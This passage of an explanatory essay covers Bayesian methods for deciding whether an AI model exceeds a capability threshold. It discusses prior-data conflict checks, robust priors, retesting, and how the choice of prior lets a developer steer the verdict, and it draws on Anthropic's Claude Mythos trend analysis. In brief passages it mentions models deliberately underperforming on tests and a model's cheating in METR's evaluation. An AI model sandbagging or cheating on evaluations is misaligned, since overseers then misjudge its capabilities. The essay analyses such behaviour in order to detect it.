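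The check isolates the prior by reducing the data to a minimal sufficient statistic, the most compact summary that keeps all their information about the true value. Once this summary is known, the distribution of the remaining data provably doesn't depend on the prior, so the remaining data can't be used to tell whether the prior is bad. For repeated scores with normal errors, the summary is their average, and the check reduces to the formula above.

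The check also works for pass/fail tasks. Evans and Moshonov give an example with 10 attempts and a Beta(5,20) prior, which has a mean success rate of 20%. The tail probability is about 1 in 8,500 for nine successes and 74% for one. With the earlier Beta(1,19) prior and 50 attempts, the tail probability falls below 5% only if the model succeeds at least 9 times. Zero successes is the most likely result under this prior, so the check cannot flag a model that fails every task on purpose.

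The result of the check can also depend on the rule for when the assessor stops testing. Under a flat prior and a fixed number of attempts, every number of successes is equally likely, so no result can conflict with the prior. If the assessor instead tests until the first success, and it comes on attempt 51, the tail probability is 1/51, or about 2%. The posterior is the same as for one success in a fixed 51 attempts. Evans and Moshonov explain that testing until a success assumes that success is possible, while the flat prior allows a success rate of zero.

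### Measuring how far the posterior moved

Evans and Moshonov's general rule adds up the probability of every result whose density is no higher than that of the observed one, but density depends on the scale. Suppose the prior predictive distribution for a model's time horizon is centred on 4 hours with a standard deviation of one doubling, and the measured horizon is 1 hour. On the doubling scale, the tail probability is 4.6%. In hours, short horizons have a higher density relative to long ones, and the tail probability is 29%.

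Nott, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict Using Prior-to-Posterior Divergences*, propose a check that does not depend on the choice of scale. They measure how much the data changed the assessor's beliefs by calculating a divergence, a single number for the difference between posterior and prior. They then compare it with the divergences that data drawn from the prior predictive distribution would produce.

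In the normal case, one common version, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

ln(u_0/u) + [u² + (y − y_0)²]/(2u_0²) − ½

Only y depends on the score, and the distance between y and y_0 is proportional to the distance between the score and y_0. In the running example, the divergence is 0.38 for a score of 96 and 2.63 for a score of 108. A score farther from y_0 always gives a larger divergence, so the tail probability for 108 is again 0.15%. The newer method gives a different result only for less symmetrical problems.

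### A conflict between two models

In *It's not "prior-data conflict"*, Andrew Gelman objects to the term. Data can conflict with a prior only through a model of how the data arose, so the conflict is between a prior model and a data model, and either may be wrong.

Gelman's example is a sharp rise in Mississippi's fourth-grade reading scores after a change in education policy. Many earlier claims of dramatic gains came from selection or manipulated data. In the sceptic's prior model, Mississippi's policy is a random draw from a population of past school reforms. In the data model, the scores are unbiased and would have stayed roughly flat without the reform. The data model could be wrong if, for instance, schools held back more weak readers before the test.

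A capability assessment also combines a prior model, in which the new AI model continues the pattern of earlier ones, with a data model, in which its score scatters evenly around its true capability. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as success instead of failure raised the time horizon by more than four doublings. Whether Sol conflicted with the trend therefore depended mostly on how cheating was scored, which is part of the data model.

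Checking the measurement model first, as Evans and Moshonov recommend, only partly answers this objection. A single score of 108 fits a true capability of 108 perfectly, so it can't expose a bad measurement model. Results on individual tasks provide more information. For example, it would be surprising at any level of ability for a model to solve the hardest tasks but fail many easy ones, and the assessor could look for leaked answers. But if weak prompting lowers every result evenly, the pattern across tasks looks normal.

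### When the check misses a bad prior

A low tail probability is a reason to investigate, but a high one is weak evidence that the prior is right. The table shows how often a check at the 5% level would flag the conflict when a model's true capability is 102 and the prior mean is 90.

| u_0 | u_m | Chance of flagging the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 95% |
| 4 | 4 | 59% |
| 4 | 8 | 25% |
| 8 | 4 | 8% |
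| 1 | 4 | 84% |

The fourth row is of little concern because the prior already allowed for a capability of 102, which is only 1.5 standard uncertainties from the prior mean when u_0 = 8. Evans and Moshonov show that as the prior becomes extremely wide, the tail probability approaches 1 and the check detects no conflict.

An imprecise test is more dangerous because it both weakens the check for conflict and gives the prior more influence. With u_m = 8, a model that scores exactly its true capability of 102 has an exceedance probability of 1.7% and passes. The tail probability is 18%, so the check does not flag a conflict.

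Errors that the new score shares with earlier ones also change the calculation. In the predecessor example, the prior mean was 93 and the formula gives a standard deviation of √(25 + 16) = 6.4. If the two tests share 12 of their 16 units of error variance, the shared part cancels from the difference between the scores, and the standard deviation falls to √(13 + 4) = 4.1. A score of 102 is then 2.2 standard deviations above expectation instead of 1.4, so the check is more sensitive, but it cannot detect the shared error. If the same weak prompting lowered both scores by 6 points, the new model would still look on trend.

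### False alarms across many models

Nott and colleagues point out that, for continuous results, the tail probability is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 if the prior and the measurement model are right. A 5% cutoff therefore gives a false alarm for one model in 20 on average. Someone who tests 20 models independently has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

Dividing the 5% cutoff by the number of models keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. For 20 models the cutoff becomes 0.25%, and the score of 108 would still count as a conflict. But a stricter cutoff will miss more real conflicts. Investigating unnecessarily usually does less harm than missing a dangerous model, so an assessor might reasonably keep the 5% cutoff and accept some false alarms.

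The same problem arises when an assessor analyses one model in several ways and reports the most surprising result. The tail probability is also not the chance that the prior is wrong. Nott and colleagues treat it as a measure of surprise, and explicitly not of evidence.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the bent trend

In April 2026, Anthropic had to interpret a departure from trend when its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored well above the line that earlier Claude models had followed on the company's capability index, the AECI. Anthropic built the index by combining its internal results with public ones from Epoch AI, but few evaluations and models appeared in both sets, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch's public index.

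To look for acceleration, Anthropic kept only the models that had set a new high and used each one's best configuration. It then fitted two straight lines, one before a breakpoint and one after, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

That range is wide partly because the latest breakpoint leaves only one model after the break. Mythos Preview arrived about two months after Claude Opus 4.6. If the same jump had taken four months, the slope between those two models would have been half as steep. A reader also can't tell from a slope ratio alone how often ordinary scatter would produce a ratio of 1.86.

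Anthropic addressed this with a walk-forward check, refitting the entire index at each past release date with only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it first appeared. This is a good test for false alarms, although the system card doesn't give a false-alarm rate. When Anthropic also removed groups of benchmarks and models to test the result, an upward bend remained, but its size varied significantly. Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the new model's strengths.

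The prior predictive check gives a rough measure of how surprising a result is. Anthropic fitted one line to eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Anthropic's later 95% interval for Mythos Preview, 156.2 to 162.8, implies a u_m of about 1.7. With that u_m, the tail probability is 0.3% if the line's forecast has a standard uncertainty of 1 point, and 2.7% if the uncertainty is 2 points. Anthropic's resampling probably understates u_m, so it could be twice as large. Combined with a forecast uncertainty of 2 points, that would raise the tail probability to 14%. A break was likely, but less certain than the slope ratios suggest.

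### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic's threshold gives an AI-driven doubling of progress as an example. Anthropic reasoned that a trend without acceleration would rule out such a doubling, but that an upward bend would still need an explanation. It gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused a doubling.

Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. They reported no significant help from the AI models available at the time. Anthropic considered this its most direct evidence, but kept the details secret and shared more of them only with external reviewers, so the public can't assess the evidence.

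The timing also mattered, because the models that might have sped up the development of Mythos Preview were its predecessors, and its own effect would appear only in later models. This limits the method. A trend break can at best point to an earlier model, and by the time the break appears, the company may have been using the new model for months.

Anthropic's next reason was that making researchers more productive doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, because testing ideas also takes computing power. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. By its estimate, doubling the speed of progress would take roughly ten times the reported productivity gain, or about a 40-fold gain. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt instead estimated that a fourfold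 speed-up of labour would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. If progress grows as a power of productivity, his figure implies that a gain of about 5.6 times is enough for a doubling. The two estimates therefore differ greatly on how close the threshold was. METR later told Anthropic that it suspected the staff had overestimated their productivity gains, which would put the threshold further away under either estimate.

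Anthropic followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real, but smaller than staff had first thought, or different. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a human's plan. Anthropic acknowledged that checking only positive claims introduced some selection bias.

These reasons explain why the break occurred but give no grounds for doubting that it did. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model.

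### Seven months ahead on cyber benchmarks

An outside analysis found a similar jump in the narrower field of cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and compared the models with a linear trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

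Some critics had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally capable. Epoch AI traced part of this dispute to two versions of Mythos Preview. An early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5, while the April version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Several benchmarks were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference. An assessor could therefore have missed the conflict by testing the wrong version or using tests that were too easy.

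The benchmarks mainly measured how well models exploit known vulnerabilities. The evidence on finding new ones illustrates Gelman's point. Reports of serious vulnerabilities across 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. These figures show a jump in ability only if people were searching about as hard as before. Anthropic's programme for defenders offered up to $100 million in credits, so the increase may partly reflect extra spending. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in the code library curl, which its maintainers had already searched with other AI tools.

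### Did later models stay on the steeper line?

The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the old trend. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), took this as evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead because of its greater size, and suspected that Anthropic had also waited longer than usual before evaluating it. Opus 4.8 was on the old trend. Neither model set a new high, so Anthropic's method left both out of the slope ratio. The method can therefore register a jump while leaving out later models that return to the old trend.

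Claude Mythos 5 set a new high in June. Anthropic found that it was above the old line by about the same amount as Mythos Preview, a pattern that did not look like compounding acceleration. Mythos 5.1 continued this pattern in September. The table compares the observed gains with the gains expected from each slope. Each observed gain comes from a single fit of the index, because the values shift when Anthropic refits it.

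| Step | Days | Old slope (13.6 points a year) | Slope ratio 1.86 (28.8 a year) | Slope ratio 4.3 (67.4 a year) | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 | 63 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 11.6 | 2.4 |
| Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 | 84 | 3.1 | 6.6 | 15.5 | 2.5 |

Both gains are close to the old slope. The steepest line is clearly wrong as a forecast. The evidence against the 1.86 line is weaker, because the combined gain of 4.9 points is only about two standard deviations below the predicted 11.6. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump that raised the whole line without speeding up later progress. An assessor building a prior for the next Mythos model should therefore use the old slope and a higher starting point.

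Claude Opus 5's result complicates the explanation based on size. In July it became the first Opus model above the old trend, with a score of 162.1, statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5. Anthropic called the evidence "not conclusive" and did not interpret it as a further change in slope. If Opus 5 is smaller than the Mythos models, size alone can't explain why both are above the old trend.

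Even if the trend has returned to its old slope, AI could still be speeding up research considerably. Anthropic believes that using recent models internally has been a key factor in *maintaining* its current pace. Without that help, the trend might have flattened. This weakens Anthropic's argument that a trend without acceleration rules out AI-driven acceleration. By November the disagreement had sharpened, and Mowshowitz titled the section of a review on Mythos 5.2 and this threshold "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

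## Revising the posterior when prior and result conflict

After a check has flagged a conflict, the assessor still needs an exceedance probability. In the running example, the normal prior gives only 36% for a score of 108, compared with 97.7% without a prior, and the posterior is no wider than usual. (Figures for AI models in this section are invented.)

The model fails the 5% rule either way. But a developer who hears 36% may conclude that the model is probably safe, and nothing in the calculation shows that anything is wrong.

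### Why normal distributions always compromise

The weights on the prior mean and the score depend only on u_0 and u_m, so in the running example the estimate is always halfway between the prior mean and the score, however far apart they are.

This happens because the logarithm of a normal density falls with the square of the distance from the mean, so one large gap lowers the density more than two gaps half its size. A true capability of 108 matches the score but is 4.5 standard uncertainties from the prior mean. A true capability of 99 is 2.25 standard uncertainties from both the prior mean and the score, and its posterior density is about 158 times as high. The posterior therefore centres on 99, a value that neither the prior nor the score supports.

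Pass/fail data have the same problem. Walter, Aslett and Coolen (2016), in *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors*, give the example of an engineer who expects 75% of a type of component to survive to a certain age and treats that belief as worth 8 observations. If 12 of 16 tested components survive, the posterior mean is 75%. If none survive, it is 25% with the same variance, which they call "a false sense of certainty".

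### A mixture prior

One remedy is to admit in advance that the prior might be wrong. The assessor puts 90% of the weight on the original prior and 10% on a much wider one, also centred on 90 but with u_0 = 20. Bayes' theorem then updates the two weights as well as the two curves:

new weight of wide prior = 0.1·f_wide / (0.1·f_wide + 0.9·f_narrow)

Here f_wide and f_narrow are the densities that the two priors assigned to the observed score before the test. Under the narrow prior, scores have a standard deviation of √(16 + 16) = 5.7, and the density at 108 is 0.00045. Under the wide prior, the standard deviation is √(400 + 16) = 20.4, and the density is 0.0133, about 30 times as high. The odds of the wide prior rise from 1:9 to about 3.3:1, which raises its weight from 10% to 77%.

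The narrow prior still gives an exceedance probability of 36%. The wide prior gives a posterior centred on 107.3 and an exceedance probability of 97%. Weighting these probabilities by 23% and 77% gives 83%. The combined posterior has a standard uncertainty of 5.1 instead of 2.8, so its uncertainty now reflects the conflict between the prior and the result.

Including the wide prior changes little when the prior and result agree. For a score of 96, the weight of the wide prior falls to 5%, and the exceedance probability is 1.3% instead of 0.7%. The highest passing score drops from 100.7 to 98.7, so a model can no longer pass with a score above the threshold.

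The mixture works less well for moderate conflicts. After a score of 102, the wide prior has a weight of only 20%, and the exceedance probability is 19%, compared with 69% from the score alone. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues found the same pattern in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024), which simulated medical trials that used data from earlier patients. Errors peaked at moderate conflict, where the old data were already misleading but the mixture still gave them weight.

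### How wide the second prior should be

It seems cautious to make the second prior as wide as possible, but if its weight stays at 10%, this does the opposite:

| u_0 of the wide prior | Its weight after a score of 108 | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77% | 83% |
| 200 | 33% | 57% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 39% |

An extremely wide prior spreads its probability over so many scores that it gives 108 even less than the narrow prior's already low probability. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox, and the usual advice is to avoid very wide components.

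Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025) show in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* that the paradox disappears if the assessor chooses the weight and the width together. They suggest asking experts which result would leave them unsure whether the old data were still relevant, then calculating the weight from the answer. The 90/10 mixture with u_0 = 20 implies that the assessor would be unsure at a score of about 105.5. An assessor who would be unsure at 102 should put 31% on the wide prior instead of 10%. With u_0 = 2,000, an assessor who would be unsure at 105.5 would need to put 89% on the wide prior.

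If weights of 10% and 89% can describe the same attitude to a surprising score, the weight means little unless the assessor also states the width. This complicates a common reading of the weight, found in *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019), as the probability that the old data are irrelevant. On that reading, an assessor could estimate the weight from how often earlier models broke the trend. A question about a score seems easier to answer honestly than one about the weight.

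### Heavy-tailed distributions

A similar remedy uses a single curve with heavier tails. Student's t distribution looks much like a bell curve in the middle, but its density falls as a power of the distance from the center instead of exponentially. Lower values of its degrees of freedom parameter give heavier tails. The table uses 4 degrees of freedom and a scale of 4.

| Score | Normal prior | Mixture prior | Student's t prior | No prior |
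|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| 102 | 7.9% | 19% | 26% | 69% |
| 108 | 36% | 83% | 81% | 97.7% |
| 114 | 76% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.98% |

The assessor can put heavy tails on the measurement error instead of the prior, and this choice matters enormously. For a score of 108:

| Which distribution has heavy tails | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 36% |
| The prior | 81% |
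| The measurement error | 9% |
| Both | 45% |

When the prior and the score conflict, the posterior stays closer to the one with lighter tails. A heavy-tailed prior allows for an occasional model far from expectations, so the posterior moves toward the score. It stays near the prior if the measurement error is heavy-tailed instead, because an occasional score can then be far from the model's true capability. When both have the same heavy tails, the posterior is nearly flat from 92 to 106, which fairly reflects not knowing which to believe. *It's not "prior-data conflict"*, Gelman's post on conflicts between models, accepts any of these changes to the model as long as the analyst is open about them.

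O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of proofs that the less favoured source eventually loses some or all of its influence as the conflict grows. The proofs cover fairly simple models, though, and describe what happens in the limit, whereas an assessor has to decide about a gap of 12 or 18 points.

Heavy tails help less when the prior is far too confident. Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, shows that as the scale of a t prior shrinks towards zero, the prior no longer gives way to the data. If the assessor had set the scale to 1 instead of 4, the exceedance probability after a score of 108 would be 39%. This is a large improvement on the normal prior with u_0 = 1, which gave less than one in a billion billion, but it is still far from the 97.7% given by the score alone. Gagnon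 proposes priors with even heavier tails for such cases. The whole approach assumes that the data can be trusted, which Gagnon calls a strong assumption.

### Discounting past data

Medical statisticians face this problem when they want to supplement a small trial with results from earlier ones. The power prior raises the likelihood of the old data to a power δ between 0 and 1. As *Augmenting Treatment Arms With External Data Through Propensity‐Score Weighted Power Priors* explains, δ = 1 pools the old and new data fully and δ = 0 ignores the old data.

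If the prior is normal and comes entirely from old data, the discount divides u_0 by √δ. With δ = 0.25, u_0 doubles from 4 to 8. A score of 108 then gives a sensible exceedance probability of 89%. But a score of 96 gives 7.3%, so the model fails even though its score doesn't conflict with the prior. A fixed discount loses prior information even when there is no conflict, whereas a mixture keeps most of it until a conflict appears.

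δ can instead be estimated from how well the old and new data agree, but two data sets provide very little information about it. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) proves that if δ has a flat prior, with a mean of 0.5, its posterior mean rises only to 0.6 even with unlimited data in perfect agreement. *ANPP* (2024) cites a proof that δ converges to zero if the old and new data differ at all. An assessor comparing one new model with one predecessor has the same problem, because they also have only two data sets.

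A meta-analytic prior uses several past trials to estimate how much trials normally differ and to predict the next one. The robust version adds a vague component, as in the mixture above. This approach is the closest medical equivalent to a prior fitted to many earlier AI models.

Researchers running clinical trials use these methods less carefully than the theory assumes. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* (Weru, Calderazzo and colleagues, 2026) found 37 mid-stage trials that borrowed information this way, 23 of them from outside the trial. The most common method among those 23 was a fixed discount, which doesn't change when the prior and the result conflict. Among the trials using robust mixtures, the weight on past data ranged from 0.1 to 0.95, and in half of them the researchers didn't explain their choice. In only one trial did they plan a check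 like the one in the previous section.

Robust priors don't remove the risk of error either. Ratta and colleagues analyzed a hypothetical trial with 50 control patients, who don't get the new drug, and past data worth another 100. When the past data were accurate, the chance of detecting a useful drug rose from 60% to 80%. At the worst level of conflict between the past data and the trial, the chance of approving a useless drug rose from 5% to about 17%. Jesse, Uschner and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Methods Incorporating Baseline Covariates for Borrowing Historical Control Data*, consider it well known that no method can use past data to detect more useful drugs while strictly controlling false positives. In an example from *WOW* (2025), three robust methods all turned a non-significant result (p = 0.105) into a significant one by borrowing from incompatible past data.

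The same tradeoff applies to capability thresholds. A model just above 100 passes 5% of the time without a prior, about 57% with the normal prior centred on 90, and about 37% with the mixture. The mixture is safer than the normal prior, but an assessor who wants a 5% error rate for every such model can't rely on either prior.

### Calculating with a whole class of priors

An assessor who can't defend a single prior can update many priors and report the range of results. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, argue that this range should widen when the prior and the data disagree. They point out that varying only the prior mean doesn't have this effect. The table shows the range of posterior means for prior means from 88 to 92.

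| Score | u_0 fixed at 4 | u_0 anywhere from 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 89 to 91 | 89 to 91 |
| 96 | 92 to 94 | 92 to 95.2 |
| 108 | 98 to 100 | 98 to 104.8 |

With u_0 fixed, every posterior weights the prior and the result in the same proportion, so the range is always 2 points wide. When u_0 also varies, some posteriors stay near the prior while others move toward the result, and the range grows with the conflict. For a score of 108, the exceedance probability runs from 24% to 91%. That is less satisfying than a single answer of 83%, but it shows how much the probability depends on the assessor's confidence in the prior.

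Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, use a class that doesn't restrict priors to bell curves. The assessor draws a lower and an upper curve and allows any prior that fits between them before rescaling. Updating the two boundary curves is enough to find the highest and lowest possible probabilities. Suppose the lower curve is the original prior and the upper one is four times as high everywhere. If p is the original exceedance probability, the highest value in the class is

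4p / (4p + 1 − p)

A score of 96 then gives at most a 2.6% probability that the model exceeds the limit, so it passes under every prior in the class. For a score of 108, the range is 12% to 69%. But two boundaries of the same shape can change the odds by at most a factor of four in either direction, whatever the score, so the range of odds doesn't widen by a larger factor when prior and result conflict. It does so only if the upper boundary has wider tails than the lower one.

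If the assessor bases the verdict on the highest probability in the class, the range also leaves less room to tune the prior.

### When the score is surprisingly low

Now suppose the prior mean is 104 and the model scores 92. The score alone gives an exceedance probability of 2.3%, so the model would pass. Including the normal prior raises that probability to 24%, so the model fails.

A mixture weakens the prior's pull whether the score is unexpectedly high or low. It made the assessor more cautious about a score of 108, but here it makes the assessor more lenient. With 10% of the weight on a wide prior centred on 104, the exceedance probability for a score of 92 falls from 24% to 20%. For a score of 88, it falls from 7.9% to 3.6%, which turns a fail into a pass for a model that everyone expected to be over the threshold.

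One argument for treating unexpectedly low and unexpectedly high scores differently is that a model can more easily score below its true capability than above it. A broken tool, a weak prompt or holding back can make a model with a true capability of 104 score 92. Solving tasks beyond its ability is much harder, at least if the answers haven't leaked and the grader catches cheating. Trusting a misleading low score can also do more harm than trusting a misleading high one, because it may lead to the release of a dangerous model without safeguards.

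The harm of wrongly passing a model is a weaker reason than it seems for choosing a prior strong enough to outweigh low scores. The 5% rule already treats wrongly passing a model as 19 times as bad as wrongly failing one, so such a prior would count that harm twice. It would also no longer represent what the assessor believes. Some models really are less capable than expected, and their developers could not show this if the prior outweighed every low score. The error could also carry over to later models if assessors dismissed every low score when fitting the next trend.

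The argument about accidents is better, but it concerns the test, so it belongs in the likelihood. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a fault has depressed the scores, making them average 10 points below true capability with a standard uncertainty of 8. After a score of 92, the probability of such a fault rises from 10% to 39%. Allowing for this raises the exceedance probability under the normal prior from 24% to 48%. For the earlier score of 108, the same allowance only lowers the exceedance probability from 36% to 34%.

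The prior can therefore give way equally to high and low results, while the measurement model allows for more error on the low side. This seems better than a lopsided prior because the assessor can check the 10% against evidence, such as how often past setups turned out to be broken.

### Fixing the wide component before the test

Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2022), in *Avoiding prior–data conflict in regression models via mixture priors*, propose setting the mixture weight after seeing the data. They give the wide prior the smallest weight at which the conflict check no longer flags a problem. They object that choosing the weight beforehand just corrects one subjective choice with another. Under their method, the wide prior would get no weight for a score of 96 and about 13% for a score of 108.

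That is reasonable for exploring data but has two drawbacks for a threshold decision. It uses the score twice, to choose the prior and then to update it, so the result is no longer the probability that follows from what the assessor believed before the test. It also leaves several settings open, including the width of the second prior and the cutoff for a conflict.

An assessor who can add the wide component after seeing the score can often choose the verdict. With a prior mean of 90 and a score of 100, adding it raises the probability that the model exceeds the limit from 3.9% to 8.7%, which turns a pass into a fail. With a prior mean of 104 and a score of 88, the model passes only if the wide component is included. Someone who wanted both models to pass could defend each choice separately. The assessor should therefore record the weight, width and centre of the wide component, along with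 any allowance for a faulty test, before anyone sees the score.

### When the test may be at fault

All the robust priors above resolve the conflict in favour of the score, which is a mistake if the score is wrong. After a surprising result, the assessor should therefore check the test before revising the prior. If the score is high, the assessor should read the transcripts for leaked answers and cheating. If it is low, they should look for crashed tools, refusals and attempts that ran out of time, then repair the setup.

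The next step is to retest the model, preferably on fresh tasks, because repeating the old ones would repeat much of the error. Suppose the model that scored 108 takes a second test with u_m = 4 and independent errors. If it scores 107, the mixture's exceedance probability rises from 83% to about 98%, and the prior has almost no influence left. If it scores 95, the two tests disagree by 2.3 standard deviations, which suggests that one of them is faulty. If the assessor then finds that the answers to the first test had leaked, they should discard the 108. The original normal prior then needs no revision, and combining it with the 95 gives an exceedance probability of 0.4%.

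A retest can also settle a surprisingly low score. If the model with a prior mean of 104 scores 92 again on fresh tasks and a repaired setup, even the normal prior gives an exceedance probability of only 4.2%, so the model passes. But a model that deliberately underperformed could do so again, so confidence in the second score depends on how strong the evidence is that the model performed as well as it could.

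The rule for when to retest has to apply to both surprisingly high and surprisingly low scores. A developer who investigates only the high scores will find only the errors that made its models look more capable than they are. Until the investigation ends, it makes sense to treat the model as above the threshold, since a few weeks of unnecessary safeguards usually do less harm than releasing the model too early.

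## How far the choice of prior can change the verdict

Robust priors and retests help an assessor who wants the right answer. But the assessor may be the developer, which avoids delays and costly safeguards if its model passes. Whoever chooses the prior can then choose the verdict. In the running example, a score of 96 passes with a prior mean of 90 and fails with a prior mean of 102, and a developer can usually find some reason to expect little of its own model. (Figures for AI models in this section are invented unless they come with a source.)

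A developer can base a defensible prior on a model's predecessors, capability trends, training compute or a reference population, and the means of these priors can differ by 10 points or more for the same model. The developer could try all of them after seeing the score and publish the one under which the model passes. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can often only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, accept that choosing a prior this late could count as "a form of cheating". In their example, a study gives an estimate of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2. A researcher who likes the result can centre the prior on 0.3, and one who finds it too high can centre it on −0.3. They see the timing as more of a problem than the priors themselves.

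In metrology, Göb and colleagues insist that a prior used in industry must come from past data or structured interviews with experts, not from arbitrary conjecture. A developer who followed this rule could still pick the most convenient of several defensible priors.

### Working backwards from the verdict

We can measure how much a verdict depends on the prior by running Bayes' theorem in reverse: fix the verdict, then calculate the prior it needs. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who applied it to extrasensory perception in 1950. If someone correctly guesses 20 random digits in a row, the odds that the ability is real rise by a factor of 10^20. Anyone whose starting odds were better than 1 in 10^20 should now think the ability is more likely real than not. Believers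 and sceptics don't have to agree on a prior, because each can check whether their own starting odds were above that figure.

For a capability threshold, the model passes the 5% rule if the posterior mean y is at least 1.645 posterior standard uncertainties below T. Substituting the formulas for y and u and solving for the prior mean gives

y_0 ≤ T − (u_0²/u_m²)(m − T) − 1.645·(u_0/u_m)·√(u_0² + u_m²)

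With a score of 96 and u_0 = u_m = 4, the right side is 100 + 4 − 9.3 = 94.7, so the model passes with any prior mean below 94.7. The check for prior-data conflict hardly restricts the developer, since every prior mean from 84.9 to 94.7 keeps the tail probability above 5%. The verdict can depend on whether the developer expected 94 or 95, and nobody can predict capability that precisely.

Some statisticians reject the reverse calculation because it lets a researcher pick the prior that gives the desired conclusion. Held and colleagues answer that researchers don't have to use it this way, and that readers can use it to judge whether the required prior is believable.

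In *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials*, Best, Price and colleagues (2021) tested how much a conclusion depended on the prior. They had an interest in the result, because they worked for GSK and were analysing the company's own asthma drug. The trial included 551 adults but only 25 adolescents. The adolescents on the drug had 33% fewer attacks, but the 95% interval ran from 83% fewer to 168% more. The analysts then used a mixture prior, with some weight on the adult results and the rest on a vague component. The drug showed a convincing benefit in adolescents only if the weight on the adult results reached a threshold between 0.65 and 0.70. Readers who would give the adult results less weight can reject the conclusion without redoing the analysis. If the adolescents had instead had 25% more attacks on the drug, the required weight would have been 0.95. According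 to *NP-LEAP* (2026), such "tipping point" analyses have become common when companies borrow past data in submissions to regulators.

### An overconfident prior does more than a low one

Now suppose the model scores 104, above the threshold. The table shows the prior mean that would still pass it.

| u_0 | Highest prior mean that passes a score of 104 | Tail probability of the score | Weight of the prior, in tests |
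|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86.7 | 0.2% | 1 |
| 2 | 95.3 | 5.2% | 4 |
| 1 | 98.1 | 15% | 16 |

With u_0 = 4, the developer would have to claim a prior mean below 86.7 to pass, and the conflict check would flag that prior. Halving u_0 raises this bound to 95.3, which sounds much less optimistic about staying under the limit, and a 5% check no longer flags it. Claiming more certainty therefore helps a developer that wants a pass more than claiming that its model is less capable. Reviewers will probably argue mostly about the prior mean, although u_0 gives the developer more room to change the verdict.

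The last column can be used to challenge such a prior. Held and colleagues describe how to convert a prior into the size of the study that would justify it. For example, dismissing the result of a large trial of steroids against COVID-19 would require prior evidence equivalent to a trial with 1,038 patients in each arm and no difference in deaths. Similarly, a prior with u_0 = 2 has four times the weight of the capability test, so a developer who uses it is claiming to already have the equivalent of four independent tests.

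I doubt many developers could support that claim. In the earlier examples, u_0 was 5 when the prior came from one predecessor and 4.3 when it came from a regression on 20 models, before any allowance for errors that old and new scores share. If reviewers require a u_0 of at least 4, no score above 100.9 can pass under a normal prior that also passes the conflict check.

### A more precise test leaves less room

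For some scores, the model passes under one prior and fails under another, and the conflict check flags neither prior. The table shows the range of these scores.

| u_m | Number of tasks | Range with u_0 = 4 | Range with u_0 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1× | 89.8 to 100.9 | 90.0 to 104.1 |
| 2 | 4× | 95.3 to 98.8 | 94.9 to 100.4 |
| 1 | 16× | 97.9 to 98.9 | 97.7 to 99.4 |

The width of the range is 3.92·u_m²/√(u_0² + u_m²), so when u_m is well below u_0, halving u_m cuts the width to roughly a quarter. The same effect appears with the score of 104. If u_0 and u_m are both 2, the developer would need a prior mean of 91.3, and the tail probability would be about 1 in 130,000.

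The objection that the choice of prior can change the verdict is very serious for a short test and fairly minor for a long one. Tests of frontier models are often closer to short tests because the models saturate them, and adding more tasks of the same difficulty would help little.

### Why leaving out the prior is no escape

A regulator that bans priors still makes an assumption about prior knowledge. According to an annex to JCGM 106, in OIML's edition, ignoring that knowledge implicitly assumes it is "so meagre as to have a negligible effect". This is often reasonable for a voltmeter with no history, but strange for a model whose predecessor the developer has tested for months.

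For pass/fail tasks, it isn't clear what leaving out the prior means. Suppose again that the threshold is a 5% success rate and the model fails all 50 attempts. Statisticians call all three priors below uninformative.

| Prior | Scale on which it is flat | Exceedance probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1), uniform | Success rate | 7.3% | Fail |
| Beta(0.5,0.5), Jeffreys | Angle whose squared sine is the success rate | 2.3% | Pass |
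| Beta(0,0), as a limit | Logarithm of the odds | 0% | Pass |

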